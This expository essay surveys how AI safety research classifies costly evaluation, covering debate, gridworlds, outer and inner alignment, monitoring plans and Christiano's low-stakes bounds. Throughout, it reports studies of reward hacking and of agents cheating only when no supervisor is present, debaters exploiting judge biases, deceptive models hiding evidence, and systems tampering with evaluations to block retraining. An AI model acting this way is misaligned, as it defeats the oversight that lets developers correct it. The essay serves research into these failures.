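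Suppose, for example, that one debater claims to know how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). It must also state how many lie in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 30 splits a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Counting the primes one by one would take about a billion such checks.

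For the long proof, one debater might claim that a certain lemma contains the first mistake, and the two would argue until they had narrowed their disagreement to a single inference. A judge with basic training might be able to check that inference without understanding the rest of the proof. Debate thus replaces the assumption that someone can judge the whole proof with two weaker ones: that the judge is right about the last step, and that, as Irving and colleagues put it, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

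With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need a moderate amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, not a prediction about people. Their original scheme could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the number of steps grows only polynomially, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

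The judge's share of the work can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which one side writes down the result of every step of a computation and the other names one faulty step. The judge checks only that step and its inputs. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a fixed function that both debaters and the judge know. Under those assumptions the right answer exists by definition, and debate solves a pure problem of cost. The theorem offers nothing to the partners who disagree about old papers, because they have no agreed function for the judge to check.

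Debate can also help with informed oversight. If a robot has hidden dirt under a rug, the opposing debater can win by telling the inspector to lift the rug. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should expose deliberate lies even if it does not refute them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also proposes giving debaters tools to look for deception inside each other and show the judge what they find.

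Irving and colleagues are less sure about judgements that depend on concepts the judge does not have, or on weighing many kinds of evidence that cannot simply be added together. In those cases a debater may never reach a step that the judge can check. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, because a successful lie could do great damage and an honest "we cannot tell" does little.

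### How close real judges come

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit and had to identify it, while two agents saw the whole image. With pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

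People have made smaller gains on harder questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI did not improve it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so judges who read a debate were still far from an ideal evaluation. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

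Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second criticizes it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds after the first criticism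 made no measurable difference, although in theory debate gets much of its power from additional rounds.

Judges also respond to things other than the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge an AI system that is usually, but not always, correct. If such a bias persists, training on more debates will teach the system to exploit it, and a method meant to reduce the cost of evaluation ends up with a misspecified objective.

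Carro and colleagues report mixed early evidence from training by debate. Kenton and others (2026) found that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and others (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate need not be perfect to be useful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines a safety argument that also relies on a setting that tolerates some errors.

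Elasky and colleagues took all their accuracy figures from code and logic problems whose answers they already knew, so that they could check the judge's verdicts. They leave open whether the results would hold for tasks such as creative writing and designing scientific experiments, where no program can check the verdicts.

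## Where later divisions of AI safety put costly evaluation

Debate and amplification are methods of scalable oversight, the only problem that the 2016 paper placed under costly evaluation. Most later divisions of AI safety have no category between a wrong objective and faulty learning, so researchers who use them have to put a shortage of evaluations in another category. For example, a robot trained to reduce visible dirt may learn to hide messes. Another robot may be trained on correct evaluations but get too few of them, and throw out a ticket for tomorrow's concert. A division can put these two failures in different categories even if it has none for costly evaluation.

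### Specifying objectives and tolerating errors

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues divided the field into two kinds of research. *Value specification* aims to make it easier to express what people want as an objective function. *Error tolerance* aims to build systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective doesn't quite match what people want. They conceded that the distinction can be blurry, since people also value protection from programmers' mistakes.

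Neither heading concerns the price of an evaluation. Among the eight research topics that Taylor and colleagues list, three cover parts of the problem.

The ticket robot belongs under *inductive ambiguity identification*, detecting when the training examples don't determine how to treat a new case. Taylor and colleagues explicitly include here the problem of recognizing when the data are insufficient to specify the correct reward, which Amodei and colleagues treat as scalable oversight. They illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks were all photographed on a sunny day and the American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and would query a person about such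 cases.

One method they discuss is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and acts only when all the remaining rules agree. Suppose the office robot is considering two rules, one that all slips of paper are rubbish and another that only out-of-date slips are. Last year's receipt is rubbish under both rules, so the robot throws it out without asking. Tomorrow's ticket is rubbish under only the first, so the robot asks, and the answer eliminates one rule. Since every question eliminates at least one rule, a robot that starts with 1,000 rules, one of them correct, asks at most 999 questions however many offices it cleans. The guarantee fails if the correct rule is not among the 1,000, because the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer. Efficient versions of the method exist only for simple sets of rules.

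The dirt robot fits better under *generalizable environmental goals*, which concerns systems that should change the world and not just their own sensor readings. For example, designers who want a system to put food in a room might train it using signals from a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button on seeing food. An object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from the right angle would produce the same three signals as a real sandwich.

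Taylor and colleagues distinguish *informed oversight* from scalable oversight, which they describe as dealing with expensive feedback. Informed oversight deals with systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, whether or not feedback is expensive. For example, a system that writes novels might copy an existing one and disguise the wording, and a reader could miss the plagiarism even with plenty of time to read.

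Soares and Fallenstein, whose earlier agenda supplied the two main headings, counted ambiguity identification as value specification. By that classification the ticket robot has a specification problem, though not in the 2016 paper's sense. Taylor and colleagues expect systems to learn human values from examples, so the examples serve as the specification, and too few of them leave it incomplete. Infinitely many examples of every kind would complete it, so an incomplete specification, unlike a reward for hiding dirt, can pass the perfect-learning test.

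This division groups together problems that have the same remedy. Taylor and colleagues see the same technical challenge in ambiguity and in distributional shift, which the 2016 paper put under faulty learning, because in both cases a learner has to notice that its examples don't cover the current one. But the grouping leaves out the limit on how many questions the owner will answer. If the robot finds 10,000 ambiguous objects and its owner will answer only 100 questions, it has to deal with the other 9,900 without an answer.

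### Visible and hidden reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) replaced the imprecise division with an exact one. It presents small simulated worlds, each with two reward functions. The agent receives the visible reward, R, but never observes the performance function, R*, which measures what the designers want. A world poses a *robustness* problem if R and R* are identical and a *specification* problem if they differ.

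Four of the 2016 paper's five problems fit this scheme easily. Side effects and reward hacking became specification problems, and safe exploration and distributional shift became robustness problems. Leike and colleagues left out the fifth problem, scalable oversight. They wrote that they had found it harder to build as a gridworld and did not consider it unimportant.

A program can calculate R* at every step of a gridworld almost instantly, so costly evaluation doesn't arise there. The experimenters could have withheld rewards artificially, but then the definition would have been hard to apply, because it compares two functions that each give a number for every step, and a step without a score would be missing one.

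In the *absent supervisor* environment, one of their worlds, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. A virtual coin toss at the start of each episode determines whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. An agent that steps on the tile loses 30 points in R only if the supervisor is present, but it always loses 30 in R*. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the resulting scores.

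| Path | R, supervisor present | R, supervisor absent | R* in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut over the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long way round | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The best policy under R takes the long way when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. It averages 44 under R but only 29 under R*. More episodes reinforce this policy, so R fails the perfect-learning test if cheating counts as harm. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in this environment for a million steps, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

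Now suppose the software leaves the tile's punishment blank in unsupervised episodes, instead of recording a punishment of zero, and the designers still judge the agent on every episode. The task becomes semi-supervised reinforcement learning with evaluations on half the episodes. An agent that assumes the tile is equally bad in unsupervised episodes will predict a score of 17 for the shortcut and go the long way. The category changes because a missing punishment now means "unknown" instead of "zero", although the floor plan, the supervisor and the designers' wishes are the same as before.

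The blank alone doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still needs a reason for its assumption. Its evaluations are equally consistent with the tile always being bad and with the tile being bad only when a supervisor is present. A supervisor was present in every episode with a full evaluation, just as the sun was shining in every photograph of a Soviet tank, so more supervised episodes would not help. Leike and colleagues suggest that a learned reward predictor could "extend the supervisor's will in their absence", but only if it generalizes to unsupervised episodes.

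The cheating depends more on whether the agent can tell if a supervisor is present than on how rare supervision is. If the agent couldn't tell, the shortcut would save it 6 points but lose it an average of 30p points, where p is the chance of supervision. The long way would then be better whenever p was above 20%, even if the software recorded every missing punishment as zero. Leike and colleagues mention randomized inspections as a possible remedy of this kind. When the agent can see that nobody is watching, a larger punishment doesn't work, because the shortcut still earns 47 points and the long way 41. For the same reason, designers couldn't repair the reward by multiplying each observed penalty by N/n. That correction works only if the agent doesn't know in advance which episodes will count.

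The version with an unseen supervisor also shows how the gridworld definition differs from the perfect-learning test. At p = 50%, R still omits half of the punishments, so it differs from R* and the problem counts as a specification problem. But the long way is best under both functions, so a perfect learner would do no harm. Leike and colleagues set a stricter standard than the 2016 paper did because they require the two functions to be identical.

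They also offer a less formal way to tell the categories apart. An agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, since it would earn more reward by doing so, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. The ticket robot, for example, is trying to throw out only what nobody wants, so it would gain by asking about the ticket, while the dirt robot would gain nothing from learning that its user dislikes hidden messes. By this criterion, a shortage of true evaluations resembles a robustness problem, as the separate-source view would suggest.

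### Language models in the same environment

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the gridworld tests with language models that read each grid as text. They first tested four models without training them on the task, using prompts that gave the grid and the possible moves but no objective or reward. They then trained smaller models on the visible reward by reinforcement learning. The table compares their results for the absent supervisor test with the scores that three fixed policies would get if the supervisor were present in exactly half the episodes.

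| Policy or model | Visible reward R | Hidden reward R* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long way | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Always the shortcut | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| Shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training, two of three runs | About 25 | About 10 | About 15 |
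| Qwen2.5-14B after training | About 40 | About 25 | About 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the results obtained without training as specification gaming, meaning that the models exploited a flaw in the reward. That description is too strong for this environment. The four models preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. They also had no way of knowing that the tile was forbidden. A policy that always takes the shortcut scores 15 points lower on R* than on R simply because R omits half the punishments.

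The largest trained model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 in visible reward. A model that always takes the shortcut averages at most 32, so this one must have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes while still crossing it in unsupervised ones. It had apparently learned to respond to the supervisor, as the older algorithms had. This is an inference from approximate scores, and Çağatan and Zhao had to end that run before training fully converged.

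Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, saying the models settle on the shortcut before they discover the safe path. But discovering the safe path would not be enough in unsupervised episodes, where R gives it 41 points and the shortcut 47. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history, and rewarding more varied output. None of these prevented the cheating. The specification view predicts this, because all four change how the model pursues R but not R itself. Çağatan and Zhao did not test an agent that treated the unsupervised tile as unscored.

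Gallego came closer to such a test by giving language models information about R*. After each batch of episodes, a model rewrote its own instructions based on what had happened. One group of agents received a warning for every step that was dangerous under R*, including steps in unsupervised episodes. A comparison group read "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when a step had been dangerous, so those agents could mistake a missing evaluation for a report that the episode was safe.

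With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median hidden score was 25 with true warnings and 17 with the false all-clear. With Gemini 3 Flash, the median was 41 in both groups, but the worst of the three runs scored 41 with true warnings and 17 with the false all-clear. The paper's text gives a score of 41 for both models with warnings, which doesn't match its table for Claude. Accurate warnings seem to help, but three runs per group are too few to say how much. In a separate test with Claude, false warnings on 20% of harmless steps lowered the hidden score from 41 to 17. Gallego supplied the missing evaluations in a reduced form, so these results don't show whether an agent could have inferred them.

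### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and other researchers at DeepMind proposed three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what designers want, the *design specification* is what they build, and the *revealed specification* is the objective that best describes what the finished system does. Rudner and Toner later used the first two. With all three, we can locate each robot's failure.

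| Robot | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt robot | A clean office | No visible dirt | No visible dirt |
| Ticket robot | Throw out only what nobody wants | The same, with a few true answers | Throw out every slip of paper |

The dirt robot does what its designers built it to do, so its failure is a gap between the ideal and design specifications. The ticket robot's designers gave it the right goal but it learned the wrong rule, so its failure is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. A limited evaluation budget can cause either failure.

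A robot with a fitted reward model is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what its designers regard as the design specification. If it is the reward model, an error in the model creates a gap between the ideal and the design. If it is the inspectors' verdicts, and the model is a tool for learning them, the same error creates a gap between the design and what the robot does.

Designers can use the three levels to trace a failure without deciding what to call it. But the name "specification problem" is less useful, because Ortega and colleagues apply it to any mismatch between the ideal and revealed levels. A robot that mops an electrical outlet also reveals an objective that nobody wanted, so all three of the 2016 paper's sources could produce specification problems in this sense.

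### Outer and inner alignment

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is about whether people would like a model that was trying to optimize the training objective. *Inner alignment* is about whether training produces a model that is trying to achieve that objective.

Outer alignment resembles the 2016 perfect-learning test, since both judge the objective separately from the learning process. But the test applies to a system that has learned perfectly, while Hubinger asks only about a model that is trying. A robot that is trying to please its user might still mop an outlet because it doesn't know any better. Hubinger comes closer to the 2016 test when he judges iterated amplification by what it would produce with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training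 time. The training data would then be the human and AI team's answers to every possible question, which would require unlimited evaluations. He notes that an infinite training distribution is impossible in practice.

Neither definition specifies which function counts as the training objective when evaluations are scarce. For example, the reward model Û overrates hiding a mess because all 300 inspections it was trained on happened to show honest cleaning. A robot that trains on Û learns to hide messes.

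| Function called the training objective | Would people like a model that tried to optimize it? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| U, the inspectors' full verdict | Yes, if the inspections are sound | Inner |
| Û, fitted once to 300 inspections | No, because hiding a mess scores well | Outer |
| Û, with continual refitting to new inspections | Yes, if the inspections eventually correct the error | Depends on how many inspections the limit includes |

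Every row describes the same robot and the same 300 inspections. The failure is one of inner alignment to someone who says the designers trained the robot to satisfy the inspectors, and one of outer alignment to someone who says they trained it to maximize Û. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement between the separate-source and specification views is then about what to call the objective.

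Leaving out the reward model doesn't always settle whether costly evaluation is a separate source of accidents. If the robot learns directly from the inspectors' scores, U is clearly the objective. But if every inspected episode shows real cleaning, a robot whose goal is a clean office and one whose goal is no visible dirt may both earn high scores, so training could produce either. Hubinger calls the second outcome *proxy pseudo-alignment*, in which a model pursues a stand-in that happened to match the objective during training. A shortage of evaluations has then produced the stand-in that designers might have chosen to save money, even though no one chose it.

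Hubinger's scheme covers cost under *training competitiveness*. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. Suppose a cleaning robot needs 100,000 practice episodes and a full inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every episode would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. This plan could be outer aligned, but it would not be competitive. The team could stay competitive by rewarding the absence of visible dirt instead, but that objective would not be outer aligned. Hubinger treats competitiveness as a condition that a safe method must meet, so cost is a reason a team might reject a safe plan but is not itself a kind of alignment failure.

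The frequency of evaluation also matters for inner alignment. In one of Hubinger's proposals, a person helped by an earlier version of the model inspects the current version for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. He thinks these inspections would probably have to be regular enough to catch deception as soon as it began, since a deceptive model might start hiding the evidence. A late inspection could therefore miss deception that the same inspection would have caught earlier. Neither Christiano's measure of cost nor a simple count of evaluations reflects this effect of timing.

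Hubinger's terms show that a good objective is not enough, because training can produce a model that pursues something else. They are less helpful for classifying an accident when a training run involves several functions. Christiano later moved from "outer alignment" to a division based on how much any single decision matters.

### Harm that a system knows about

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan to prevent AI from causing severe harm to humanity. They group risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and say the groups may overlap. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses a system to do harm. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing it will. *Structural risks* arise from interactions among many people, organizations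 or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Under these definitions, specification gaming counts as misalignment when the system knows that its developer would object. A robot that hides a mess even though it knows its user wants the dirt removed is misaligned, while the robot that throws out tomorrow's ticket because it thinks the ticket is rubbish has made a mistake. Shah and colleagues give a similar example of a mistake, in which an AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The definitions separate the two robots by what each one knew, regardless of how its designers used their evaluations.

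Knowledge is a difficult test to apply to a learned system. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias and cases in which training has taught the model that its developer is wrong. A dirt robot trained only on sensor readings might not know what its user wanted. Its failure would then count as a mistake under a narrow definition of knowledge, even though its reward was wrong from the start.

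The rest of the plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, is expected to prevent most severe ones. This excludes the kind of accident that best supports the view that costly evaluation is a separate source of accidents. Methods for coping with scarce evaluations still appear in several parts of the plan for misalignment.

The first part is *amplified oversight*, which includes debate. It aims for a training signal as good as a human overseer could give if they understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. The 2016 paper assumed an overseer who could judge correctly but rarely had time. Shah and colleagues are more concerned with an overseer who can't tell whether the work is good, though they add that the speed and scale at which AI systems operate make supervision even harder.

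The question of how to use a limited number of judgements comes later, under *robust training*. Once developers have a signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad, they still have to decide which situations to apply it to. Shah and colleagues suggest active learning, automated searches for inputs on which the model fails, and further training after release. They also suggest having the overseer explain what was wrong with an answer, since a written criticism contains more information than a score.

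Evaluation is also limited after training. Shah and colleagues propose that an inexpensive monitor check all of a system's outputs and pass the most suspicious or unclear ones to a more capable and expensive monitor. As in Bayesian optimization, the easily obtained signal determines where to look more closely but does not define success.

This plan is the most practical of the later divisions, because it covers what to do with a good evaluation. But it splits costly evaluation among oversight, training and monitoring, so a developer would have to look in all three to find out how many accidents more inspections would prevent. The plan also gives a reason other than expense for keeping evaluations out of training. A system trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to monitor a system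 during training without using the monitor's verdicts as a reward.

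## Low-stakes decisions: when occasional evaluation is enough

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed dividing the alignment problem by how much harm a single decision can do. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. An office robot that occasionally throws out a useful receipt is in a low-stakes situation, but a robot that might start a fire is not.

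For stakes to be low, all AI systems together must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from people. If they try, developers keep collecting data and training, which changes the behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every difficult case. A robot that moves to a new kind of office may work badly for a while, but it learns from its mistakes, and by assumption those mistakes do little harm.

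### Why Christiano preferred this to outer alignment

Christiano was looking for a good objective to train on, which is roughly the problem of outer alignment, but he found that term too vague for judging proposed solutions. If he assumed that a good objective makes a model generalize correctly, he might overlook how models generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't. If he assumed that models try to score well, he might end up relying on rewards for very long-term predictions, which he considered a dead end.

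Rohin Shah, who summarized the proposal for other researchers, pointed out that "outer alignment" doesn't specify whether a reward has to encourage good behaviour in every possible situation or only in those that come up in training. In a low-stakes setting, the reward only has to be good enough for the situations the system encounters, because developers can score new situations as they arise. A reward model that overrates hidden messes is tolerable if new inspections correct it soon enough.

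Shah thought other assumptions might isolate the problem equally well, such as the assumption that the system is trying to optimize the true reward. Christiano replied that it is unclear what this means when several rewards fit the training data. Shah came to agree that the low-stakes assumption has an advantage, because it describes the environment rather than the AI system. Researchers who make assumptions about the system they are designing can easily assume away the hard part of the problem.

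### The formal goal

Suppose a system makes T decisions. For decision t, let U_t(y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y and behaves as people want from then on. The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference that any single output can make to this value. The delay, k, is the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the results of a given one. Christiano's goal is a total value that falls short of an aligned system's by at most the order of

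ρk√T

where "order" leaves out constant factors. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining. Since T decisions could lose at most ρT, the shortfall as a share of everything at stake is k/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

The argument that a good objective is enough to reach this goal starts by splitting the shortfall into one part per decision:

shortfall = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

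Here y_t is what the system did and y*_t is what an aligned system would have done at that point. For example, suppose perfect behaviour would be worth 100. The system's first decision lowers the best achievable total to 98, its second changes nothing, and its third lowers the total to 95. The losses of 2, 0 and 3 add up to the shortfall of 5. No loss counts twice, because each U_t assumes good behaviour afterwards. The value that remains after one decision is therefore the starting point for the next.

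The problem is now to keep a sum of separate losses small while learning, which is the subject of online learning theory. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, moves a model's parameters a small step after each piece of feedback. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, a standard result limits the total loss relative to the best fixed parameters to

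D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, η is the step size, and G is the typical size of the feedback's push on the parameters. Small steps make the first term large because the model takes a long time to reach the best parameters, and large steps make the second term large because each piece of feedback changes the model too much. The best step size, D/(G√T), gives a total of DG√T, which explains the square root in Christiano's goal.

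Christiano gives the argument for a delay of one decision and expects longer delays to work in basically the same way. For convex losses, developers could improve on his goal of k√T by running k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy would make T/k decisions, and their combined loss would be of order k√(T/k) = √(kT).

### The step to neural networks

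The loss of a neural network is not convex, so gradient descent might settle on parameters that are far from the best. Christiano acknowledges that the bound is hard to prove in this case. He argues that failures of gradient descent hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this explanation would supply most of what the argument needs. He was prepared to change his mind if experiments contradicted him, but knew of none that did.

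One reader objected that the best learnable model may be the wrong comparison. A system can match that model and still leave its users worse off than if people or some other kind of software had done the job.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives another reason to doubt Christiano's step. Its theory implies that learning can favour a simple policy over a more complex one that performs better, and that training can abruptly turn a policy into one that works differently. The simple policy might gather resources because they are useful for almost any goal. This result relies on an analogy between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, so it identifies one way the step could fail but doesn't establish that real networks fail this way.

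### Unbiased evaluations and biased signals

Christiano's argument requires feedback that is an unbiased estimate of the expected value of what the system does. Fully evaluating a random share p of decisions, rather than all of them, can provide this. Training uses the score divided by p for each evaluated decision and zero for each of the others, so a decision with score U contributes p × (U/p) = U on average.

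The price is extra variance. With probability p the push on the parameters is 1/p times as large, so its average square rises from G² to

p × (G/p)² = G²/p

and the bound rises from DG√T to DG√(T/p). Evaluating 1% of decisions therefore multiplies the bound by ten, but the bound still grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

A fixed signal such as visible dirt adds a bias that more readings don't remove. If following the signal perfectly loses an average of b per decision, the loss after T decisions is bT. Putting the two effects together gives

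shortfall ≈ ρk√(T/p) + bT

This formula is heuristic, because it combines Christiano's goal, which nobody has proved for neural networks, with a correction for missing evaluations that comes from convex problems. Still, it separates the two accounts of costly evaluation. Expense makes p small, because designers can run only a few evaluations, as with the robot that throws out tomorrow's concert ticket. Expense also affects k, because a slow evaluation delays retraining. Misspecification appears in b, which is large for the robot that hides dirt.

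For example, take ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and T = 10 billion. If designers evaluate every decision, the first term is 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million, or about 1% of the 10 billion at stake. If they evaluate a random 1% of decisions, the term rises to about 10% of the total. The table compares these shares with the loss from a fixed signal for which b = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Decisions | All evaluated | Random 1% evaluated | Added by the fixed signal's bias |
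|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

At 10 billion decisions, the designers would lose less with the slightly biased signal than with rare true evaluations. The two perform equally at a trillion decisions, and the true evaluations do better after that. A specification error is therefore not always more damaging than infrequent evaluation, but only the problem of infrequent evaluation shrinks with experience.

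Even occasional evaluation can take a lot of work. One percent of 10 billion is 100 million evaluations, which at two hours each would take one person about 100,000 years of full-time work. If the smaller bound of √(kT) applied, 100,000 evaluations, or about 100 years of work, would give the same 10%. By this argument, rare evaluation can be enough in principle, but the number of evaluations depends heavily on a bound that Christiano stated only roughly.

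A reward model falls between the two cases. If designers never update it, its errors contribute to bT like any other fixed signal's. If they keep refitting it to random evaluations of current behaviour, its error might shrink in proportion to 1/√(pt) after t decisions. Over T decisions, these errors would add up to about 2√(T/p), which grows at the same rate as the loss from scarce evaluation. By this measure, a reward model that is always wrong but keeps improving at that rate behaves like a correct objective that is costly to evaluate.

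### Label-efficient prediction

The factor of 1/√p has firmer support in a simpler problem. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a forecaster that makes a long series of guesses but learns the true answer only when it asks, which it cannot do often. The paper gives matching upper and lower bounds, which establish how much the limit on questions worsens the forecaster's predictions.

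Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set out the method in their textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*. In each of n rounds, the forecaster chooses one of N actions, with a probability proportional to that action's weight. It then tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p. On heads, it asks for the outcome, which reveals the loss ℓᵢ that each action i would have suffered, and it multiplies each weight by

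exp(−ηℓᵢ/p)

where η sets the speed of learning. On tails, it leaves the weights alone, which amounts to recording a loss of zero for every action. Dividing by p makes up for these zeros on average.

Regret in this problem is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. If the forecaster asks about m outcomes on average, its expected regret is at most

n√(2 ln N / m)

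Substituting m = pn turns the bound into √(2n ln N) × 1/√p, so asking in a hundredth of the rounds multiplies it by ten. With two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,200 if the forecaster asks every round and about 11,800 if it asks 10,000 times. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that, with 10,000 questions, no method can guarantee an expected regret below about 1,400 on every sequence of outcomes.

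The average regret per round depends on the number of questions, m, and not on the number of rounds, n, so m acts as the sample size. A forecaster that asks 10,000 questions has the same guarantee per round over a million rounds as over a billion. Its average regret can approach zero even if the share of rounds in which it asks also approaches zero, as long as the total number of questions grows faster than log(n) × log log(n).

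The forecaster has to toss a coin to decide when to ask, because with a fixed schedule an opponent could make the unobserved rounds different from the observed ones, and the forecaster would never find out. When the timing is random, the guarantee holds even if each outcome depends on everything the forecaster has done so far, because the opponent has to commit to an outcome before the coin lands. Inspections of a robot need to be unpredictable too.

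A forecaster can ask fewer questions by choosing when to ask. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven) presents a method that asks more often when the answer is likely to matter. In favourable cases, the number of questions grows with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the forecaster asks on the order of 1,000 questions in a million rounds. In the worst case, it still has to ask in a fixed share of rounds to keep the best possible regret.

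These theorems don't transfer directly to an office robot. The forecaster learns from each question what every action would have lost, while an inspection scores only what the robot did. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when the forecaster sees the loss of its chosen action in every round but nothing about the others, regret can grow with √N instead of √(ln N). With 1,000 actions, √N is about 32 and √(ln N) is about 2.6. A system that writes text has vastly more possible outputs, so it has to generalize from one output to another, and the theorems don't cover how well neural networks do this.

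### What the argument leaves out

The argument fails when rare disasters are possible, because ρ has to be as large as the biggest loss any single decision could cause. Suppose that nearly every decision in the example can lose at most 1, but a few could burn down the building and lose 1 million. Then ρ is 1 million and the first term of the formula is 100 trillion. That is far more than the value of all the robot's work, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Evaluating every decision would not prevent the fire, because the evaluation happens afterward.

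Some harm also prevents its own correction. A system that tampers with its evaluations or stops developers from retraining it can make k effectively infinite with one decision. Christiano assumes this does not happen, and he describes the full alignment problem as the low-stakes problem plus the problem of handling catastrophes. He started with low stakes because he could define that problem precisely and did not know how to formulate the one about catastrophes.

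The argument also assumes that someone can evaluate U_t. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute it exactly, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge. He suggests the weaker goal of doing as well in expectation as an aligned system would, given what one can know at the time. But if no evaluator understands the system's work, the errors in full evaluations don't average out, so they belong in b with the errors in the easily obtained signal. Christiano accepts this and regards finding a good enough objective as the main remaining difficulty.

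Shah described the low-stakes assumption as a way of saying "let's ignore distributional shift for now". Another reader replied that the assumption removes less of the problem than it seems to, because although the model no longer has to generalize safely to new situations, the training signal still has to score them correctly when they arrive.

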